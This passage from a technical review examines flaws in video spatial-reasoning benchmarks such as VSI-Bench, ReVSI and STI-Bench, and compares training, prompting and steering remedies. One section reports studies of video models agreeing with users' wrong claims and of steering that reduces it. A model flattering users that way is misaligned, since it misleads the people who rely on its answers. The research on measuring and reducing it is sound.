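VSI-Bench has many distances under two metres. *ReVSI* has none under one metre and fewer between one and three, because a single frame often shows both objects when they are that close. *ReVSI* found that Qwen3-VL-32B's error in metres grew noticeably only at distances beyond six metres, so its relative error stayed fairly steady.

Always giving the same distance scores 32.0% on VSI-Bench and 40.1% on *ReVSI*, so a score can rise by 8.1 points without any change in ability. Qwen3-VL-32B's score rose by 8.0 points, from 57.0% to 65.0%, which is therefore not evidence that VSI-Bench underrated it. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose by 16.4 points, about twice as much as the constant answer's, though again from a small sample.

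*ReVSI* defends the new mix by arguing that heavy penalties for errors at short distances can hide real skill at long ones. That is reasonable for judging the layout of a room, but someone who asks whether a table fits in a gap needs accuracy at short range. Reporting the error in metres for each range of distances would serve both purposes.

### The repair of STI-Bench

STI-Bench asks about sizes, distances, speeds, camera movement and similar quantities, with five answer options per question. Its more than 300 videos come from ScanNet's indoor scans, Waymo's driving data and a collection called Omni6DPose. Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026), in *RESTI*, traced its 2,064 questions back to the source data and tried to recompute every answer. In the repaired version, published in September 2026, they:

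- kept 652 answers unchanged
- corrected 547
- recalculated 583 under a newly stated definition, because the original was invalid, unstated or not comparable
- dropped 282 questions that had no single answer they could establish

Fewer than a third of the original answers therefore survived as they were.

Each question comes with a detailed answer and a keyed option, and the two disagree in 1,014 cases. In one, the detailed answer is a turn of 8.03° and option B is 8°, but the key gives option C, which is 0°. Most of the disagreements are less serious. Only 173 are differences between single numbers that rounding can't explain, and another 315 involve more complex records of position. The rest include mismatched formats and coarse rounding.

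Other questions don't specify what to measure. Of the questions about camera position, 287 don't specify a time, although the camera is moving. Another 110 questions about movement name two possible subjects. A further 115 ask for "average speed", but the answer key divides the distance between the start and end points by the elapsed time, so a camera that circled the room and came back would have an average speed of zero.

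The most damaging errors are geometric. ScanNet stores object positions in coordinates that its makers aligned with the room, but camera positions in the coordinates of the raw scan. Let c be an object's position in the aligned coordinates, A the transformation that aligned them, and P(t) the camera's position and orientation at time t. The object's position relative to the camera is

P(t)⁻¹ · A⁻¹ · c.

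The released answers fit the formula P(t)⁻¹ · c, which omits the step that undoes the alignment. This error places one white table 9.15 metres from its actual position. Sun and colleagues found that the released positions were typically 2.61 metres from the nearest real object, while the corrected ones matched the scan to within a centimetre.

STI-Bench also measured camera turns in a vertical plane, so its angles partly reflect how far the camera tilted. For one ScanNet video, the answer key gives −163°, but the camera turned 147° in the other direction in the horizontal plane, so a model that judged the turn correctly would be marked wrong.

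#### Effects on scores and rankings

Sun and colleagues did not run any models on the repaired version, so its effect on scores and rankings is unknown. If the errors in the answer key are unrelated to the models' answers, they mostly shrink the gaps between models. With five options per question and a quarter of the key's answers wrong, a true lead of ten points would appear as about seven. Rankings can change if some models make the same mistakes as the key, for instance because they were trained on labels made the same way.

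The answer options probably distorted scores too. On 1,129 questions with numerical options, picking the middle number is right 46.9% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Doing this and guessing on the rest would score about 35% on the whole benchmark, close to the 37.1% that GPT-5.4 scored without video on a sample of the questions. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026), which still used the original STI-Bench in October 2026, reports a score of 41.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with video.

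The repair nearly introduced new shortcuts. In an earlier revision, Sun and colleagues placed the wrong options in questions about camera turns 7.5° and 15° to either side of the right answer, so always picking the middle option answered 179 of 185 questions correctly. They then spaced the options irregularly, which reduced that strategy's accuracy to 20.0%.

ReSTI can still contain wrong answers, because Sun and colleagues trusted the source labels. The *ReVSI* team found missing objects and bad bounding boxes in the labels of ScanNet and other collections. Any object missing from ScanNet's labels is also missing from both versions of STI-Bench.

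### Grading and human baselines

A correct answer can also be marked wrong because of its format. VSI-Bench told open models to reply with "a single word or phrase", which invites answers such as "three", but its scoring program doesn't read number words reliably. It asked proprietary models for a single number, so the two groups took slightly different tests. This flaw works against open models, so it can't explain why some of them did better on VSI-Bench than on *ReVSI*, which asks them for digits. Feeding the grader correct answers in several formats before running any model is a simple way to check for this problem.

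Some questions have many right answers, and a fixed answer key would reject all but one. *VideoReasonBench* (2025) includes questions that ask for a series of operations leading to a given end state. A language model extracts the operations from the reply, and a program carries them out and checks whether they produce that state, so any series that works gets credit. This is only possible because the videos were generated by software that can also simulate the result.

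Human scores need the same care. On VSI-Bench, people could watch the whole video as many times as they liked, while models often received 64 frames or fewer. People limited to 16 frames would probably have done worse, as people with that limit did on the Video Thinking Test. *VideoReasonBench* gave people the same videos and questions as the models and had them answer in free text, which removes some of the differences. Giving people only the sampled frames would also remove the advantage of seeing what happens between them.

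*ReVSI* reports human scores for its clips with the object removed but not for its ordinary questions. This omission matters most for measurement questions. People averaged only about 50% on these in VSI-Bench, and errors in the answer key may account for some of the points they lost. Gemini 3 Pro averages 62% on the three types of measurement question in *ReVSI*, but there is no way to tell whether that is above or below the human level without having people answer the same questions from the same frames.

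## Whether training or prompting repairs the failures

To repair these failures, some researchers train the model further, while others leave it unchanged and alter the prompt, the video or the way the software picks the answer. Most report higher scores, but a score can also rise because the model learned a test's usual answers or became more likely to reject any question. A remedy is more convincing if it also works on questions with true premises and on clips from which the object being asked about has been removed.

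### Training on pairs of answers

Preference training gives a model two answers to the same question and makes the better one more likely. Kulkarni and Fazli (2025), in *VideoPASTA*, used it against three kinds of mistake: wrong positions (spatial), wrong order (temporal), and losing track of a person or object between distant parts of a video (cross-frame). They built their training pairs as follows:

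1. A fairly large open model, InternVL2.5-38B, wrote ten questions about each of 3,000 videos.
2. The model they wanted to improve answered each question from densely sampled frames. This was the preferred answer.
3. The same model then gave three wrong answers, one for each kind of mistake. It received only one frame per second and instructions to make an error, such as describing a half-hidden object as fully visible.
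4. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B, threw out weak pairs, which reduced 90,000 possible pairs to 7,020.

For a video V and a question q, with preferred answer r⁺ and wrong answer r⁻, training reduces

loss = −log σ(0.1 · [log p(r⁺ | V, q) − log p(r⁻ | V, q)]),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers are equally likely, and it shrinks as the preferred answer becomes more likely than the other.

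Qwen2.5-32B has no access to the video, so it can detect when two answers contradict each other but can't determine which one is true. Some preferred answers are presumably wrong, since they come from the model whose failures the training is meant to fix.

Kulkarni and Fazli trained models on preferred answers contrasted with wrong ones. Across seven general video benchmarks, InternVL2.5-8B gained 3.6 to 4.1 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 0.5 to 1.9. When InternVL2.5-8B was trained on the preferred answers alone, no score rose by more than 0.6 points, so the contrast with wrong answers matters. The source of the questions also matters, since InternVL2.5-8B gained only 0.3 to 1.2 points when it wrote its own.

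Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the spatial questions in VideoMME rose from 63.6% to 78.6%. Its score on the whole benchmark rose by only 1.9 points, so VideoMME presumably has few spatial questions. None of the seven benchmarks is a dedicated spatial test like VSI-Bench.

Kulkarni and Fazli also had GPT-4o write adversarial questions about 100 videos. Some are unanswerable, and the tested model should point that out. The others are multiple-choice questions where "None of the above" is correct. The table shows the percentage that Qwen2.5-VL-7B handled correctly before and after training.

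| | Unanswerable, before | Unanswerable, after | None of the above, before | None of the above, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 38.4 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 51.1 |
| Temporal | 35.2 | 49.7 | 39.5 | 52.8 |
| Cross-frame | 31.8 | 33.1 | 36.7 | 38.2 |

The temporal gains are large, but they may not depend on the deliberate errors. An earlier method called TPO, which uses 10,000 preference pairs about time, reached 48.2% on the unanswerable temporal questions, almost as high as VideoPASTA's score. The cross-frame gains are too small to mean much.

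Every question in the table calls for a rejection, so a model could improve its scores by rejecting more questions overall, without getting better at recognizing bad ones. The seven general benchmarks can't rule this out, since they consist mostly of multiple-choice questions with no option to reject.

The training pairs also contain wrong answers to sound questions, as opposed to misleading ones. In one pair, the preferred answer describes boats near a shore and the wrong answer claims that there are none. If many pairs are like this, training could discourage the model from reporting that something is absent, which is the right answer when the object has been cut from the clip. Testing the trained model on such clips would show whether this happens.

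### Training a model to check the premise

Li and colleagues, who built the still-image benchmark *Judge Before Answer*, also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to examine a question's premise before answering. The model first learned from worked examples that analyze the premise. Then, in reinforcement learning, it wrote several answers to each question, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The score rewarded the right format, the right verdict and sound reasoning. A language model judged the reasoning, to discourage right verdicts reached through arguments that contradict them.

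The benchmark's "coverage" rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. On the same assumptions as before, the model now catches about 70% of false premises, up from 64%, and wrongly rejects about 11% of true ones, down from 12%. Its discernment therefore rose from about 52 to 59 points, which a greater tendency to say no can't explain.

Users would still see many mistaken objections. If 50 of 1,000 questions had a false premise, the model would catch 35 of them instead of 32, and it would wrongly reject about 107 of the 950 valid questions instead of 114.

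It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from looking at the images. The same automatic process produced the training and test questions, so the model may have learned how that process words its false premises. In the film-clip study by Nguyen and colleagues, a classifier that read only the text identified 73.4% of the visual premises correctly, so wording can provide strong clues even without the images. To check whether Li and colleagues' model relies on such clues, it would need to be tested without images and, separately, on premises that people wrote.

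### Spatial training on a corrected test

*ReVSI* puts models trained on spatial questions through a tougher test. It runs several of them, and the base models they were trained from, on both VSI-Bench and its rebuilt version. The averages below are calculated from the published scores and cover only the question types both tests share. Gains are calculated before rounding.

| | VSI-Bench: base | VSI-Bench: trained | Gain | *ReVSI*: base | *ReVSI*: trained | Gain |
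|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR-7B | 37.7 | 43.2 | +5.5 | 33.9 | 30.5 | −3.4 |
| VST-7B | 34.6 | 59.9 | +25.4 | 32.6 | 46.4 | +13.8 |
| Spatial-MLLM-4B | 32.1 | 52.7 | +20.6 | 23.7 | 40.5 | +16.8 |
| VLM3R-7B | 36.3 | 63.9 | +27.5 | 30.8 | 50.1 | +19.3 |

Every gain is smaller on *ReVSI*, and SpaceR-7B does worse than its base model. It scores higher than the base model on absolute distance (21.7% to 34.5%) but much lower on room size (35.1% to 18.6%) and route planning (34.1% to 20.2%). Its average of 30.5% is slightly below the 31.4% for always giving the most common answer.

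On the question types the two benchmarks share, Cambrian-S-7B averages 65.7% on VSI-Bench and 49.1% on *ReVSI*. Its largest drop is on relative distance, from 71.1% to 37.1%. A model that had learned to always name the closest object would fail *ReVSI*'s questions about the farthest one. Cambrian-S-7B has no usable base model for comparison, because its vision and language parts only learned to work together during training.

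VLM3R-7B provides the strongest evidence for spatial training. It has an extra encoder that supplies features of the scene's 3D geometry, and most of its gain over its base model remains on *ReVSI*. But almost half of that gain comes from absolute-distance questions, where the base model scored only 1.5%. A model that always gave the same distance would score 40.1%, so the base model probably had trouble giving a usable number.

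VLM3R-7B scored 61.6% on distance, still well above the constant answer, and its score on relative direction rose from 33.8% to 49.5%. These results are harder to explain as learning a plausible format. On counting, however, it scored 41.6%, below the constant answer's 52.2%.

The geometry features may not explain VLM3R-7B's score. Cambrian-S-7B scored almost as well without a geometry encoder, though it received 128 frames and VLM3R-7B received 32. Training the same model on the same questions with and without the features would show what they add. They evidently don't prevent guessing, since VLM3R-7B almost never answered 0 when the object had been removed from the clip.

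More training of the same kind doesn't help much either. Spatial-MLLM's average on the shared question types rose by 3.5 points on VSI-Bench but only 0.4 on *ReVSI* when its training set grew from 135,000 to 820,000 examples. *ReVSI* suggests that these models learn from the same faulty labels and skewed answers found in VSI-Bench. That fits the earlier finding that training on similar questions raised a model's score almost as much when it was tested without the video as with it.

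### Asking for reasoning or caution

Changing the prompt takes much less work than training. On the Video Thinking Test, Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, and the score on wrongly led questions rose by a relative 6.8% or so. For a model that starts at 39.8%, as GPT-4o did, that is less than three points. Multiple-choice scores did not noticeably improve. Zhang and colleagues think that reasoning helps a model spot a misleading hint, but a model would also improve on these questions if it just became more likely to say no.

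Nguyen and colleagues included true premises in their film-clip study, so its results can separate the two explanations. They tried a step-by-step prompt and, separately, a warning that the premise might be wrong. Each table cell gives the percentage of sound visual questions answered correctly, then the percentage of false visual premises caught.

| | Ordinary prompt | Step by step | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
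| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 / 16.0 | 9.4 / 39.4 | 58.4 / 40.8 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 / 16.2 | 44.6 / 66.4 | 70.0 / 22.2 |
| OmniVinci | 75.4 / 6.6 | 72.0 / 5.8 | 76.2 / 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 / 72.8 | 10.4 / 89.8 | 30.8 / 80.0 |

Step-by-step prompting mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Averaged over both kinds of visual question and all eight open models, it lowered accuracy by half a point, while the warning raised it by 2.8 points. Some models improved more than these averages show, such as Video-SALMONN-2 with step-by-step reasoning and Qwen2.5-Omni with the warning.

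Some of the losses may come from scoring errors. Qwen2.5-Omni's 9.4% is below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options. The software took the last valid option letter in each reply of up to 512 tokens, so it could have incorrectly scored replies that ended too early or in an unexpected format.

### Adjusting the model from inside

Nguyen and colleagues' boost to the two rejection options can also be judged as a remedy. A small network trained on 500 of their questions uses the model's hidden states to estimate how likely a premise is to be false. The boost increases with that estimate and with how far behind the rejection options are.

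Balanced accuracy rose by an average of 15 points. The models caught about 54% of false premises, up from 11%, but their accuracy on sound questions fell from about 65% to 52%. If 5% of 1,000 questions had a false premise, the models would correctly reject about 21 more of those questions but give more than 120 fewer correct answers to the rest.

A gentler setting, which limited the loss on sound questions to one point, raised balanced accuracy by 5.4 points. Out of the same 1,000 questions, that means catching about six more false premises and losing up to ten correct answers. Qwen3-Omni was the only model that improved on both kinds of question, because the adjustment also corrected its tendency to reject too much. All of these results come from the benchmark used to train the small network, so the adjustment may work less well on other clips.

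*Flattery in Motion* (2025) presents two remedies for sycophancy that don't require retraining the model. Key-frame selection picks out the frames most relevant to the question. Representation steering shifts the model's hidden states while it answers, here away from agreeing with the user. Both reduced sycophancy on the ViSE benchmark.

Better frames help a model that lacks evidence, while steering helps one that has the evidence but tends to agree with the user anyway. Steering needs access to hidden states, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models. A model steered away from agreement might also start contradicting users who are right. Reports of a fall in sycophancy should therefore include the share of true claims that the model still accepts.

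### Writing down the room before answering

For spatial questions, a prompt can ask for something more specific than general reasoning. *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt called TRACE, which makes the model write a map of the room as text and then answer. The map contains:

- a coordinate system aligned with the room, with the camera's starting point at (0, 0)
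- the camera's path, as a list of times, positions and compass directions
- every object separately, with its appearance, the time it first appears, its estimated coordinates in metres and what it is near

The table compares average scores on VSI-Bench. The grid is the 10-by-10 floor plan that Yang and colleagues introduced with the benchmark.

| | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) | Grid (%) | TRACE (%) |
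|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.6 | 53.7 | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 36.3 | 29.8 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 39.8 | 37.5 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

TRACE was the best prompt for all three models, but its lead over the grid is tiny for Gemini 3 Pro. A prompt that only told Gemini to split the question into smaller ones raised its score to 59.5%, so most of its gain doesn't depend on the detailed map. The set-up can also matter as much as the prompt. *ReVSI* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.5% on a small sample of VSI-Bench without such a map.

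When Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the map and answered from it, replacing Gemini with Qwen2.5-VL-72B hurt performance more at the writing stage than at the answering stage. This agrees with the evidence that models mostly go wrong in recovering the layout.

The camera's path was a particular weakness. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B had to answer from its own map alone, leaving out the path lowered its average score from 31.1% to 29.2% but raised its relative-direction score from 33.2% to 37.2%. Errors in its estimates of the camera's movement seem to have misled it about directions.

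Qwen2.5-VL-72B's counting score fell from 33.4% to 22.1% with TRACE, even though listing every object separately should help with counting. The prompt asks for plausible coordinates, which a model can supply from its knowledge of ordinary rooms rather than from the video. Clips with the chairs removed would be a good test of this, because any invented chair would appear in the list.

### Showing the room from another angle

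A written map can only contain what the model has worked out for itself. Ma, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Then Re-reason*, instead use separate software to reconstruct the room and give the model a second look:

1. The model watches eight frames of the video, writes down its reasoning and gives a provisional answer.
2. A program called VGGT builds a 3D cloud of points, by default from 100 frames of the same video.
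3. Software renders a new clip from these points, as if a camera flew diagonally across the room while looking down at an angle.
4. The model receives eight frames of the new clip together with its earlier reasoning, and keeps or changes its answer.

The nine open models in the main test gained between 1.0 and 8.5 points on VSI-Bench. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 30.5% to 35.8%. The second look corrected 11.2% of its answers and spoiled 4.4%, so the model did not simply change its answers to fit the new clip. On STI-Bench's questions about static scenes, seven models gained between 0.1 and 8.0 points, but errors in the benchmark's answer key make these gains hard to interpret.

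Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 24.8% on VSI-Bench. Its score fell to 23.5% when it reconsidered its answers while rewatching the original frames, but rose to 29.5% when it was given the new view. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model was held back more by missing evidence than by too little time to think.

The rendered view may help partly because it contains more of the video. VGGT receives 100 frames, while the model without the rendered view receives only eight, too few to answer many of the questions. *ReVSI* reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 57.4% on VSI-Bench with 64 ordinary frames, far above the 35.8% it reached with the rendered view.

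The prompts differed as well, so the number of frames may not explain the whole difference. Still, giving the model more of the original video is the simpler remedy, and Ma and colleagues' method takes about 11 seconds per question instead of one. To show that the new angle itself helps, they would have to compare their method with a model given the same 100 frames directly.
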